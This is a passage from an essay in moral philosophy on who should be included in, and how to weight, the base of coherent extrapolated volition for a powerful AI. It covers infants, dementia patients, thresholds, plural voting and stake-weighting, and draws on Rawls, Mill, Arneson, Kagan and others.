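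Rosati herself objects that a person's good must connect with what they care about. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains that an adviser may need emotional capacities the person lacks, and the advice may then fail to move the person. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate recommends it. Norlin suggests a milder standard, under which the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing. This would still allow a good deal of extrapolation for most adults, but it would remove much of the help Walter needs and nearly all of the help Mina needs. Walter's concern for other patients would connect the advice with something he cares about, even if he could not understand it.

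Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach was unworkable. One of his objections was that a person's informed selves at different times would give conflicting advice. The LessWrong post responds by proposing a parliament, in which versions of the person from different starting times and paths of development vote and trade with one another. This seems reasonable for an adult. For a baby, choosing the members of the parliament means choosing among upbringings, so the earlier difficulty returns. The post also warns that if most of someone's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing members at random could leave the vote to mad versions of that person.

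In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel also held that the limitations full information removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do. His example was a first kiss, which nobody can experience as a first after many others. Childhood is full of such experiences. Adult Theo might remember loving the dog and sincerely regard it as a minor matter, but he would no longer be judging as a boy for whom the dog was half the household.

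Sobel's grimmest objection is that an ideal self, used to a much richer life, might think the actual person better off dead. The LessWrong post compares this with how we might view our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. Extrapolating Walter could produce that comparison. Yudkowsky replies that the judgement reflects a known human bias, since losses typically feel about twice as bad as equal gains feel good. The AI would have to correct for this anyway to get consistent preferences out of a human mind. It would also give the extrapolated Walter an accurate model of how the actual Walter experiences his days, so he could see the pleasure in them. This is a good reply when the judgement rests on comparison, but it doesn't help if Walter always believed, for considered reasons, that a life with dementia was not worth living.

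David Enoch asked in 2005 why a theory that bases a person's good on their attitudes should idealise those attitudes. A fresh battery can make a watch's reading more correct only if the watch tracks the time rather than determining it, and on such a theory a person's attitudes determine their good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people an accurate view of their options, so that what they want is the option as it really is. He compares this with cleansing the palate before tasting ice creams, which helps reveal someone's favourite flavour without assuming in advance what it is.

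Sobel's reply justifies telling Fred about the diamond and telling Theo about chocolate. It gives much weaker support for extrapolating Mina into an adult, because that would give her new tastes as well as a better understanding of the flavours. The argument that present capacity does not matter seems plausible because of cases like Fred's, but those cases do not support the part of the argument about maturity.

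### Restoring a mind and completing one

Yudkowsky mentions infants and people with Alzheimer's disease together, but for an AI, adding what is missing would be a different task in each case. Walter's letters, past choices and friends provide evidence of his earlier character, so the AI would have something definite to aim at in restoring him. If it produced a restored Walter with no interest in other people, it would have good grounds to suspect a mistake. It could not check a completed Mina in a similar way, because many quite different adults would be equally plausible.

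To restore Walter, the AI may have to fill gaps from other people's accounts of him, because a scan of his brain may not contain what the disease has destroyed. He may also have come to care about new things since he became ill. If he used to despise singing and now loves it, the AI should not treat that love as damage merely because it is new. Restoring Walter is easier to justify than completing Mina only if it preserves what he cares about now.

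Some people have no earlier competent self to restore and are not expected to develop into typical adults. *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1977, concerned one such person, a man of sixty-seven with a profound intellectual disability and leukaemia. The trial judge put his mental age at about two years and eight months. The question was whether he should have chemotherapy, which his two physicians advised against. *Reconciling Quinlan and Saikewicz* explains that the court adopted a test of "substituted judgment", under which a probate court tries to decide as the patient himself would.

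It is hard to see what that could mean for someone who had never been able to make such a decision. One reason against chemotherapy was that Joseph Saikewicz would suffer its side effects without understanding why. Imagining that he understood would remove that reason, but as he was, he could not make the choice. *D.C. May Apply Best-Interests Standard for Surgical Consent* reports that a federal appeals court later allowed officials to ask what was in the interests of patients who had never been competent, without trying to reconstruct a choice.

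Eden Lin's *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* gives some support to that approach. Lin imagines a baby whose life is full of pleasure and who later acquires the capacity to value things, but for a while values nothing. If an adult's welfare depended entirely on getting what they valued, his would fall from high to zero when he acquired that capacity, although his experiences had not changed. Lin concludes that welfare does not require a capacity to value, in babies or in adults. If so, an AI could know a good deal about how Mina or Saikewicz was faring without extrapolating either of them. It could use that knowledge to protect them, but it would not know what either of them would want for anyone else.

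## Counting everyone above a line equally

If an AI cannot tell what Joseph Saikewicz would want for anyone else, it gains little by putting him in the extrapolation base. It also has no obvious reason to give a philosopher more influence than a bus driver, since both have wants that they would stand by. A threshold scheme fits both of these thoughts. If cᵢ is person i's reflective capacity and T is the minimum that a designer chooses, the weights are:

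wᵢ = 1 if cᵢ ≥ T, and wᵢ = 0 if cᵢ < T

Suppose, with invented scores, that Mina has a capacity of 0.05, Walter 0.35, Theo 0.4, Leila 0.75 and a thoughtful adult 0.95. With T at 0.3, everyone except Mina counts, and Walter's volition has the same weight as the thoughtful adult's. With T at 0.5, Walter and Theo don't count either. Democracies run elections roughly this way, using age as a proxy for capacity.

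Anyone who defends the scheme has to explain why the gap between 0.29 and 0.3 decides whether someone counts, when the much larger gap between 0.35 and 0.95 has no effect on how much they count. Philosophers have mostly worked on this problem while trying to explain why human beings are equals.

### Rawls's circle

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) argues that moral persons have a claim to equal justice. Moral persons are beings who can have a conception of their own good, expressed in a plan of life, and a sense of justice, an effective desire to act on fair principles. Some people have more of these abilities than others, so it may seem that the abilities can't be a basis for equality.

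Rawls replies with the idea of a range property, which a thing has whenever it falls within certain limits. His example is being inside a circle of radius 1. The point (0, 0) is at the centre and (0.9, 0.3) is close to the edge, since 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.90, but both are inside and neither is more inside than the other. The point (0.9, 0.5) is outside, since 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06.

A critic can still ask why it matters only that someone is above the line, and not how far above it they are. Rawls thinks people ask this because they assume that morality aims to maximise something. If the aim were to produce as much satisfaction as possible, differences in people's capacity for satisfaction would matter at every level. His own theory sets fair terms between persons, so it gives us no reason to look for such differences. He treats a greater sense of justice as a natural asset like any other. An unusually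 impartial woman may make a better judge and receive the benefits of that office, but she has no greater claim to basic liberty.

Whether Rawls's reasoning helps an AI's designer depends on what the extrapolation is for. If it is meant to estimate the best possible future, it resembles the maximising theories, and people who are better sources of evidence might deserve more weight. If it is a settlement between people who have to share a future, Rawls's reasoning carries over well. Arbital describes CEV in both ways, as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence that we could align perfectly and as a target that people with conflicting hopes could accept without being "jerks" to one another.

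Rawls sets his minimum low and defines it as a potential that people ordinarily realise in time. This includes infants, and he would treat people who have temporarily lost their capacity similarly, so Clare counts too. He says that people who lack moral personality more or less permanently "may present a difficulty", and he leaves them aside. Yet he also says that justice protects those who could have taken part in the original agreement but for fortuitous circumstances. Alzheimer's disease is surely such a circumstance, so on a generous reading this would cover Walter and perhaps Saikewicz, and the line would exclude hardly anyone.

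Rawls is a poor authority for excluding people. He claims that moral personality is sufficient for equal justice but leaves open whether it is necessary. Even if it were necessary, he thinks withholding justice on that ground would be unwise, because the risk to just institutions would be too great. He also admits that his account of equality is not "literally argument" but a natural completion of his theory.

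### Respect, and being able enough

Ian Carter has tried to supply the missing reason for ignoring differences above the line. In a 2011 article, Carter argued that respecting people as agents means treating them as opaque. Once someone has reached the minimum, others should not look further to rate how well that person reasons. Carter calls this attitude opacity respect. *Basic Equality Revisited* (Carter 2021) adds that people can adopt it without denying that the differences exist. A society constructs political status, and can and should attach it to the range property rather than to the varying abilities underneath.

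The idea is familiar from voting. A polling clerk who asked people to explain inflation before giving them a ballot would insult them, even those who explained it well. But teachers and employers rate people's reasoning all the time, so Carter has to show why some relationships require opacity and others do not. An AI that extrapolates people's volitions also has to examine their minds in detail. Perhaps it could study what each person wants without grading them, much as a doctor can know a great deal about patients' bodies without ranking them.

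However, opacity applies only to people at or above the line. To find out whether Walter has reached it, someone has to inspect the abilities that others would otherwise leave private out of respect, and he is likely to find this more humiliating than a healthy adult would. If the inspection is an indignity, that is a reason to put the line where nobody needs to be inspected.

Daniel Wikler defended a threshold differently. Writing in 1979 about people with mild intellectual disabilities, he suggested that being competent for a task means being able enough to do it. Ability beyond that level may improve someone's performance, but it gives them no extra authority. For example, a tenant who understands a lease well enough to sign it has as much right to sign as a professor of property law.

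This works well when some level of ability is plainly enough for the task. It is much less clear what would be enough to help set the aims of a very powerful AI. If the task is to work out what humanity should do, perhaps no living adult is up to it, which is why Yudkowsky would extrapolate even the wisest people. If the task is only to supply a starting point for extrapolation, caring about something may be enough, and Theo and Walter can do that. Wikler's argument therefore supports either a line that nobody reaches or one that nearly everybody over two or three years old reaches. It gives little support to a line that ordinary adults reach but Theo does not.

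Wikler also saw that people who are now comfortably above a threshold could later fall below it. According to *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023), he argued that a cognitively enhanced majority would be justified in restricting the liberties of unenhanced people for their own good, just as the majority now restricts people it considers incompetent. If enhanced people made contracts and medical choices far more complicated, abilities that are sufficient today might no longer be enough.

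The article defends the unenhanced on classical liberal grounds, although it accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent ones. Such a defence needs a minimum that stays fixed when other people improve. In CEV, a designer could begin with such a minimum but could not guarantee that it would last, because the participants may rewrite the procedure and a later majority might regard 0.95 as a very poor score.

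### Height and residence

Richard Arneson doubts that anyone has justified ignoring the differences above a line. In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999), he imagines a theory that bases moral status on height and makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, someone six foot eight ought to rank above someone barely over six feet. Declaring that the extra inches do not matter gives no reason to ignore them. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, calls this the variations objection.

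Arneson applies it to Rawls. People differ in how committed they are to behaving fairly and in how well they can work out what fairness requires, and Rawls never says how much of either is enough. Arneson asks us to compare a perceptive saint with a thoughtless villain who is only just above the line. He can't find the mistake in the claim that the difference between these two matters as much as the difference between the villain and a being just below the line.

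One solution would be to use an ability that a being either has or lacks, perhaps Frankfurt's second-order volitions. Arneson objects by imagining a deer that, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its desire to graze and wants that desire to stop moving it. The deer has not reasoned about anything, and this feeling hardly makes it a person. He also imagines aliens who reason carefully about what is good and whose desires nearly always agree with their conclusions. They never form desires about their desires, but it would be strange to deny them full moral status.

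Followers of Kant may say that the important ability is setting goals for oneself, which people either have or lack. Arneson imagines a creature with so little brain power that it sets a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and only to eat lunch. Strictly speaking, the creature has the ability, but we value the ability to set sensible goals at a reasonable pace while responding to complicated reasons, and that varies from person to person. Arneson thinks the ability to try to do what is right also varies, since people's genes and upbringing make trying easier for some than for others.

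Even on the minimal account, reflective capacity comes in degrees, because caring does. Theo's love for the dog connects more of his thoughts and plans than a toddler's attachment to a blanket does. Arneson suggests that philosophers may have concentrated too much on cognition and too little on sympathy, friendliness and love. Including these would improve Walter's position, but people differ in them as well. Kirby argues that defenders of this kind of equality have confused range properties with "bare properties". Both are all-or-nothing properties defined in terms of something that varies. It matters which sort a designer has in mind, because an argument for counting everyone who has any capacity at all does not by itself justify counting only those who have enough.

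Arneson's comparison with height is persuasive because, in the imagined theory, taller is better. Many lines have no such theory behind them. A town may give a library card to everyone who lives within its boundary because the council wants to serve its residents and uses the boundary to identify them. Nobody thinks that living nearer the center is a merit or that it should entitle people to borrow more books.

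Reflective capacity is a little like both height and residence. It resembles height in that more of it usually gives an AI better evidence of where a person's reflection would lead. But the extrapolation already accounts for the quality of that evidence, through spread and muddle. The weight is meant to reflect whose future this is, and for that purpose capacity works more like residence, because it shows that there is someone with wants of their own to consult. A designer who reasons this way can answer the variations objection, but only for a low line. A high line would have to rest on the claim that more capacity is better, which raises Arneson's question again.

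Arneson considers a more practical defence of equality, which is that even if differences in rational ability mattered in principle, people are bad at measuring them and prejudiced when they try, so equal citizenship might be the best working rule. He doubts that this is the whole justification. American constitutional law gives equal protection to people with severe dementia, whose reduced capacity is not in much doubt. The practical defence would also weaken if an AI could measure capacity more accurately and with less prejudice than people can.

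### Neighbours on either side of the line

The variations objection concerns people above the line, while *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* sets out a related objection to the line itself. It seems arbitrary to give a status to beings who have a property to a certain degree but refuse it to those who have very slightly less. Two women in Walter's care home might score 0.30 and 0.29. They have the same conversations, enjoy the same visitors and forget the same things, but only one of them would influence what the AI does.

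This is a relative of the ancient sorites paradox, in which one grain of sand never turns something that is not a heap into a heap. Applied to Leila, it runs like this:

1. At eighteen, Leila will have enough reflective capacity to count.
2. One day less of growing up never makes the difference between having enough and not having enough.
3. So Leila already had enough on the day she was born.

If we start from her birth and go forward, the same reasoning shows that she will never have enough. Since it proves both conclusions, it can't help us decide where to draw a line, but it does show that "enough" is vague. Rawls expects the minimum for moral personality to be vague too, but he warns against confusing this vagueness with the idea that basic rights should vary with capacity. We can be unsure exactly when childhood ends without thinking that a thirty-year-old is more of an adult than a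 twenty-five-year-old.

Arneson points out that a line can be thick. Beings below its lower edge clearly do not qualify, beings above its upper edge clearly do, and those in between have no definite status. If the edges are far enough apart, the difference between the two sides is undeniably important, so a tiny difference need not have a huge consequence. He still thinks the placing of the edges is arbitrary. An AI also has to treat the people in between in some definite way. Giving them half a share would turn the threshold scheme into a weighted one, so the designer must choose one of the edges as the cutoff.

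Simple arithmetic favours setting the line at the lower edge of the grey area. Suppose 8 billion people are clearly above the line and 100 million are in the grey area. Including all 100 million reduces everyone else's share from 1 in 8 billion to 1 in 8.1 billion, a loss of about 1.2%. Excluding them deprives each of them of their entire share. This calculation treats dilution as the only harm from wrongly including someone. If infants' extrapolated volitions were strange in the same direction, including 100 million of them could do more harm than that.

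Defenders of thresholds usually reply to the charge of arbitrariness that society needs a line somewhere, and that any of several lines would be acceptable as long as everyone knows which one applies. This is reasonable when missing the line does little harm, as with a girl who turns eighteen the day after an election and can vote in the next one. The reply is much weaker for an AI that reads everyone's mind on a single date, since a person just below the line that day might have no later chance. Repeated readings would solve this problem for her, but not for Walter, whose capacity is above the line and declining.

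### A fixed line or a judgement about each person

Designers could tell the AI to include "anyone who can reflect well enough" and let it judge each person, instead of fixing T in advance. Lawyers call this the choice between a rule and a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in when their content is decided. Lawmakers set a speed limit beforehand, whereas a court decides afterwards whether someone broke a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule takes more work to design and less to apply, so it tends to be worthwhile when the same question comes up very often.

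Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise rule about capacity costs $10 million more to design than a vague standard, and that judging someone individually costs $100 more than applying the rule. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 100,000 people. The base might include 8 billion, so human assessors would need a rule. But an AI that already has a model of every mind might be able to judge each person for an extra tenth of a cent. The rule would then become cheaper only after 10 billion people, which is more than are alive. On cost alone, a capable AI makes the standard more attractive.

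Assessing each person individually would probably also lead to fewer mistakes. Any simple rule about capacity will include some people it was meant to leave out, and leave out some it was meant to include. An AI that examined Theo himself would not have to treat him as a typical nine-year-old.

But a standard would leave the AI to decide what it means. Seth Baum's argument that designers must settle standing in advance applies here. "Well enough" could mean able to care about a dog or able to defend a plan of life, and the choice decides whether Theo and Walter count. A published rule would also let Walter's daughter find out where he stood and object before the AI acted. Under a standard, she might learn the result only afterwards, and she would have trouble showing that it was wrong. These are good reasons for a rule, but they don't favour a high line over a low one, and the rule that is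 easiest to check has no test of capacity at all.

### Everyone alive

If the threshold T is zero, everyone counts equally. Arbital applies its reasons for including very young children to other people who have no power to demand a place, such as uncontacted tribes and any people frozen after death whom future technology could revive.

Only the simple boundary covers everyone; the other reasons apply to some people more than others. Presence in the future is a powerful reason to include Mina, who may live with the AI's decisions for longer than anyone now voting. It is a weaker reason to include a woman of ninety with advanced dementia, unless the AI can cure her. The worry that relatives might take offence covers most babies and most patients, but an abandoned child has no one to be offended on her behalf. The claim that only a jerk would ignore the wishes of powerless people applies more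 broadly, although a newborn has few wishes.

Arbital calls "the people who are still alive" a Schelling point, a solution that people tend to settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's. Before anyone knows what either volition contains, she can say little to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. They might support her if they thought her volition would probably agree with theirs, but then they could just as well include their own, which makes extrapolating everyone's volition the obvious solution.

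A commenter on the page lists several other ways of assigning weight and replies that none of them is a strong Schelling point. If the purpose is to get people to cooperate, it would be natural to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal shares would drastically reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project may need. The commenter compares this with a newly appointed dictator who wants to be fair and could either redistribute all resources equally or leave everything as it is. People could justifiably complain about either choice. Enormous economic growth might satisfy those who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what the rest of the world is like, and those wishes will conflict.

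This is a serious objection to the claim that equality is the only natural choice, but it doesn't support a capacity test. Equal shares and shares based on power both arguably stand out as options, whereas people working separately would be very unlikely to choose the same threshold T. Each person would also gain from a line drawn just below their own score. Infants would do badly under the commenter's approach because they can't defect from anything.

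Arbital's own reasoning has a similar weakness. Part of its case for leaving out other mammals is that they are not sponsoring the project and will not become angry at being left out, but Mina is not sponsoring it either. Arneson discusses a kind of moral theory, developed by the philosopher David Gauthier, that derives moral rules from what self-interested individuals would agree to. Under such a theory, beings who cannot make credible threats or offers get little or no consideration. If equal inclusion rested only on political support, Mina would be included only because of her parents. The case for including her therefore depends largely on the claim that it would be wrong to ignore her, and defenders of animals can make a similar claim.

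"Everyone alive" has some hard borderline cases, such as embryos, and including cryonics patients already stretches the word "alive". But nobody loses their place in the base by becoming confused.

People in the base also may not have a say at every stage. Arbital suggests a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI would extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and let them accept or reject the result for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, this time discarding any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and if they rejected the new result, the AI would shut down safely. Mina and Walter would have no vote because neither has contributed to the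 project. The filter used in the second extrapolation tests for concern for others rather than capacity, so Walter would probably pass it easily, while a brilliant but ruthless person might not.

### Narrower and wider bases

Some people would prefer to start with a much smaller base, such as the living winners of the scientific Nobel prizes. Scanning a few hundred brains would be far easier than scanning billions, and a group with similar knowledge and goals might produce an extrapolation with less spread and muddle. Supporters also hope that people who have devoted their lives to science would be more likely than humanity in general to reach a humane result. If the first round went well, the base could then expand to include everyone.

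Critics doubt that winning a Nobel prize in physics is strong evidence about a person's character. The prize mainly rewards intelligence, and CEV is already based on what people would want if they were more intelligent. A small group from similar backgrounds might also share blind spots.

This proposal excludes Walter, his daughter and nearly everyone else. That may be less insulting to him than a line that his family passes and he fails, but it leaves him worse off. With only a few hundred laureates in the base, hardly any children or people with dementia would have a relative there to protect them. The list is also an unreliable test of present capacity, since laureates tend to be old and some may have dementia themselves.

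If practicality is the concern, a lottery would address it better. A random sample of 10,000 living humans would be small enough to study closely. Walter would have the same chance of selection as a physicist, and the sample would include infants and people with dementia in roughly their true proportions.

Moret would instead include all sentient beings, meaning all those who can have good or bad experiences. This is still a threshold, but it doesn't depend on reflection. In Moret's view, every sentient being has goals simply because it wants to have pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones. A non-negligible chance that a being is sentient is enough to include it. Mina would therefore be in the base from birth. So would a patient in a coma, unless the chance of any experience was negligible.

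Moret mainly worries that an AI guided only by human volitions might cause or permit suffering on an astronomical scale among animals or digital minds. Arbital objects that including animals might build a mistake into the procedure, whereas extrapolated humans could always choose to include them later. In its deliberately wild example of what extrapolated animals might want, they outvote humans and choose to rule as god-emperors over other suffering animals. Moret replies that uncertainty about an animal's extrapolated volition does not justify leaving it out.

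This wider base gives humans of low capacity a more secure place but less influence. Walter would stay in it unless he stopped having experiences altogether. But sentient animals vastly outnumber humans, so with equal weights every individual's share, including his, would be tiny. His wish to help other patients might have almost no effect when combined with the wishes of so many fish. The wishes that nearly all sentient beings share would still have an effect, above all the wish not to suffer. That would have served Saikewicz fairly well, since he could feel pain and fear whether or not anyone could say what he would have chosen.

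## Weighting people by degree of capacity

In a weighted scheme, the two women in Walter's care home who score 0.30 and 0.29 have almost the same say, because influence rises with capacity. The designer chooses a weight function, f, that turns person i's capacity score, a number between 0 and 1, into a weight:

wᵢ = f(cᵢ)

The person's share of influence is wᵢ divided by the sum of everyone's weights.

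The function can have several shapes. A step function jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, which is the threshold scheme. A straight line makes the weight equal to the score. A capped line rises to 1 at a chosen score and then stays flat, so everyone above that score counts equally. The designer can also sort people into a few broad bands and give everyone in a band the same weight.

Suppose 800 out of 1,000 people score 1.0, 150 score 0.7 and 50 score 0.2. In the table, the capped line reaches a weight of 1 at a score of 0.6. The broad steps give a weight of 1 to scores of 0.8 or more, 0.5 to scores from 0.4 up to 0.8, and 0.25 to lower scores.

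| Share of total influence | 800 people at 1.0 | 150 people at 0.7 | 50 people at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.6 | 84.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Cut-off at 0.75 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight line | 87.4% | 11.5% | 1.1% |
| Line capped at 0.6 | 82.8% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Three broad steps | 90.1% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Equal inclusion | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The people at 0.7 have slightly more influence with a cut-off at 0.6 than with equal inclusion, because they gain part of what the excluded fifty lose. If the designer moves the cut-off to 0.75, the people at 0.7 lose all their influence. Scoring errors have a much smaller effect under straight-line weighting. If the AI had wrongly scored this group at 0.65, its share would have fallen only from 11.5% to 10.7%. Broad steps bring back some of the sensitivity to errors, since a score of 0.8 would have doubled the group's weight.

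### Mill's extra votes

The best-known political precedent is John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government*, published in 1861, when most British adults could not vote. Mill argued that nearly everyone should have a vote and that some people should have several. If two people disagree about a matter that concerns them both, one has to give way, and Mill thought it worse for the better judgement to yield to the poorer one. In national affairs nobody has to yield completely, because an election can give one opinion more weight than another.

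Mill refused to give extra votes for property, because people often owe their wealth to luck. He preferred to test education directly, but without a reliable national system of examinations he was willing to use occupation as a rough guide. A foreman would rank above a labourer and a banker above a tradesman, if they had done the work for some time, perhaps three years. Graduates and members of the professions would also qualify. Anyone else, however poor, could earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination.

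Mill set two limits on the scheme. The favoured group must never outweigh the rest of the community, so if 100 people in a town of 1,000 qualified, they could have eight votes each but not ten. The scheme also covers only joint concerns, so in a matter that concerns one person alone, that person may follow their own opinion, however much wiser somebody else is. A confused old man's wish to stay in his draughty house by the sea seems to be such a matter, although Mill made an exception for people under tutelage.

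Mill wanted competent people to have more votes, but he still gave one to people who would use it badly. *What justifies electoral voice?* (Turner, 2024) suggests that this is because votes have two purposes for Mill. Everyone needs one vote to tell the legislature what their interests are and how things look from where they stand, which takes no special competence. Votes also steer policy towards the common good, which does take competence, so competent people should have more of them.

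An AI can learn what matters to Walter from his volition even if he is not a good judge of public policy. The case for giving other people extra weight rests on their better judgement, but extrapolation is supposed to improve everyone's judgement before the AI combines the results. To the extent that it does, an AI's designer has less reason than a Victorian parliament had to adopt Mill's scheme.

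### Fractional votes and epistocracy

Rehfeld (2011), in *The Child as Democratic Citizen*, applies a similar idea to children. He thinks that citizens need a minimum of cognitive and emotional capacity, which he calls political maturity, and that taking part in politics helps children develop it. Fractional votes would let them practise while limiting the harm they could do. A child would get one-seventh of a vote at twelve and another seventh each year until they had a full vote at eighteen. Leila, who is fifteen, would have four-sevenths of a vote, and Theo, who is nine, would not have one yet.

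Weinstock (2021), in *What's So Funny about Voting Rights for Children?*, doubts that a typical twelve-year-old is only a seventh as competent as the median adult voter, the relevant comparison if the electorate consists of real adults. Children's present ignorance of politics is also partly a result of their exclusion, because schools and parties have little reason to prepare people who can't vote. Fractional votes might also defeat their own purpose by giving children too few votes for parties to make much effort to win. Canada had about 400,000 twelve-year-olds in 2019, who would have had about 57,000 votes between them at a seventh of a vote each.

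The worry about incentives hardly applies to an AI, since people don't need practice to have their volition extrapolated. Weinstock's other objection does apply. If influence should grow with capacity, it should presumably also shrink as capacity declines, so people would lose their votes a seventh at a time in old age. A supporter of weights can accept this, but must then accept that Walter would lose influence as his capacity declines.

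The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. Epistocracy can take the form of plural voting, but *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes an article in which Brennan argues that states should not let uninformed and irrational people vote at all, because an epistocracy would be less unjust than universal suffrage. David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", objects that expertise does not entitle anyone to rule. Brennan answers that even if this is true, incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others.

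Brennan's case depends on the harm that ignorant voters do to everyone else. An ignorant person's volition is less dangerous, because the AI corrects their factual beliefs before it counts what they want. Cruel or selfish values might survive the correction, but a test of reflective capacity is a poor way to find them, because a ruthless person may reflect very well.

There is also a mathematical argument for weights. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, imagines a patient called Jones who must choose between two treatments, one of which will save his life. Four interns each have a 60% chance of picking the right one, and a specialist has a 75% chance. A simple majority of the five is right 73.4% of the time, which is worse than asking the specialist alone. The best possible rule weights each doctor by the logarithm of their odds of being right:

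w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each intern's vote has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and the specialist's has a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. The specialist prevails if at least one intern agrees but loses if all four disagree, and Jones survives 76.3% of the time.

The result holds when everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it, as with the five doctors, who all want Jones to live. Mulligan distinguishes this from cases in which a group must decide fairly between competing preferences, where there is no right answer for anyone to be competent about. Walter's wish to help other patients and his neighbour's wish for a quiet street are preferences, not estimates of the same fact. The doctors are therefore a suitable model for extrapolation only if it aims to estimate the best future rather than to reach a compromise between preferences.

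### Weighting by what is at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), also want unequal influence but reject Mill's reason for it. They argue that technical knowledge does not make people understand the interests of others or care about advancing them. In their view, experts can properly influence a decision by persuading people, but formal power should be proportional to a person's stake, meaning how much the decision affects how well their life goes.

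Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a road that would give two residents one unit of benefit each and leave a third five units worse off. Under one person, one vote, the road wins two to one. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the road loses five to two. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove more generally that when people vote according to their interests, weighting by stakes always picks the option with the greater total benefit, and the total can include extra priority for people who are badly off. The weights have to be recalculated for each pair of options, because someone may care a lot about the choice between A and B but hardly at all about the choice between B and C.

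A person with less capacity can have more at stake. Theo may live with an AI's decisions for seventy years, while his great-grandmother, who is ninety and lucid, may live with them for five. If stakes are measured in years of life, his weight is fourteen times hers. If weight is proportional to capacity, his 0.4 gives him less than half the weight that her 0.95 gives her. Years are a crude measure, and she may have far more at stake than he does on a question such as pain relief for the dying. But on most questions about the distant future, weighting by capacity reduces the influence of the people who will live in it.

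Brighouse and Fleurbaey would set a threshold of moral competence, the ability to recognise and promote one's own interests and those of others, and treat everyone above it alike. Below it, people would hold power in proportion to their competence, and trustees would hold the rest of their share. With a stake of 70 and a competence of 0.4, Theo would control 28 units and a trustee would use the other 42 for him. This adds trustees to the capped line, so the influence Theo loses because of his low score goes to someone acting for him instead of being spread among people who may not be.

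Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents, the obvious trustees for a child, are especially good judges of the child's long-term political interests, and would let the whole electorate represent children on the main political questions. In *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, Fishkin objects to extra votes for parents because voters choose for the whole community and each is entitled to an equal vote, whether or not they have children.

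Measuring the stakes is the harder problem for an AI. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that this requires a theory of justice to settle what counts as a benefit and how to compare one person's with another's. CEV leaves such questions to the extrapolated public, but a designer who weighted people by stakes would have to answer some of them before the extrapolation began.

### Kagan's few levels

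The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchy of moral status in the 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*. Moral status here concerns how much a being's interests matter, not how much influence its wants should have, but the reasoning carries over easily to the second question. Kagan's summary of the book, *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, starts from the premises that the features that make a being matter come in degrees and that, unless something prevents it, we should expect beings with more of those features to matter more. On this view, people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish.

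Kagan sees that the same reasoning would rank ordinary adults against one another. He mostly says that the differences between them are too small to bother with. For readers who want a firmer answer, he suggests judging moral rules by how well people with real human limitations could use them. The more levels of status there are, the harder it is to tell who belongs where and the more mistakes people make. He guesses that the best rules would have about half a dozen levels at most, with all normal adults on one of them.

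People with very severe cognitive impairments might be on a lower level of status. Kagan finds this uncomfortable but accepts it, and softens it with what he calls modal personhood, the idea that having been able to become a person gives someone a higher status. This would raise Saikewicz's status, as he might have had an ordinary mind. Kagan also thinks that people may be too poor at recognising borderline impairments to assign a lower level safely, except in extreme, unmistakable cases.

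The argument for a few levels is weaker when an AI does the sorting. An AI that can model every mind in detail might sort people into a thousand levels with fewer errors than a person makes with six. Kagan's reasoning would then favour weights that rise with capacity in something close to a straight line, and ordinary adults would again have different weights. A designer could still prefer a few levels because people would find the result easier to understand and check.

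### Insult and unequal standing

Mill expected people to resent exclusion but not a smaller weight. Anyone may feel insulted at "being made a nobody", he wrote, but only a fool would be offended to learn that other people's opinions deserve more consideration than his own. Weinstock disagrees, because in today's democracies an equal vote is a sign of equal standing. Unequal votes are obviously unfair when Mill applies them to adults, and Weinstock thinks only prejudice against children makes them seem acceptable for twelve-year-olds.

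A lower weight is somewhat less insulting when it is based on age. Everyone is twelve for a year, so a rule about twelve-year-olds singles nobody out, whereas Walter's 0.35 would be a judgment about him in particular. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept age as a public measure of children's competence partly for this reason, but they think that publicly ranking ordinary adults would seriously hurt those ranked low.

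Mill himself required that people be able to understand the grounds for unequal influence and see that they were just. An AI that kept the scores secret would not meet this requirement, although nobody would know whom to envy. Secrecy would also leave Walter's daughter unable to challenge his score.

### Class and schooling

Estlund doubts that a state that gave educated people extra votes could justify this to everyone with a reasonable objection. He made the argument in the 2003 essay *Why Not Epistocracy?* and returned to it in the 2008 book *Democratic Authority*. In the essay, he grants that education helps a population govern itself wisely, but it does not follow that its educated members would govern more wisely than the rest. In many societies the people with degrees are disproportionately rich, white or male, and biases that come with their position may cancel out what they learned.

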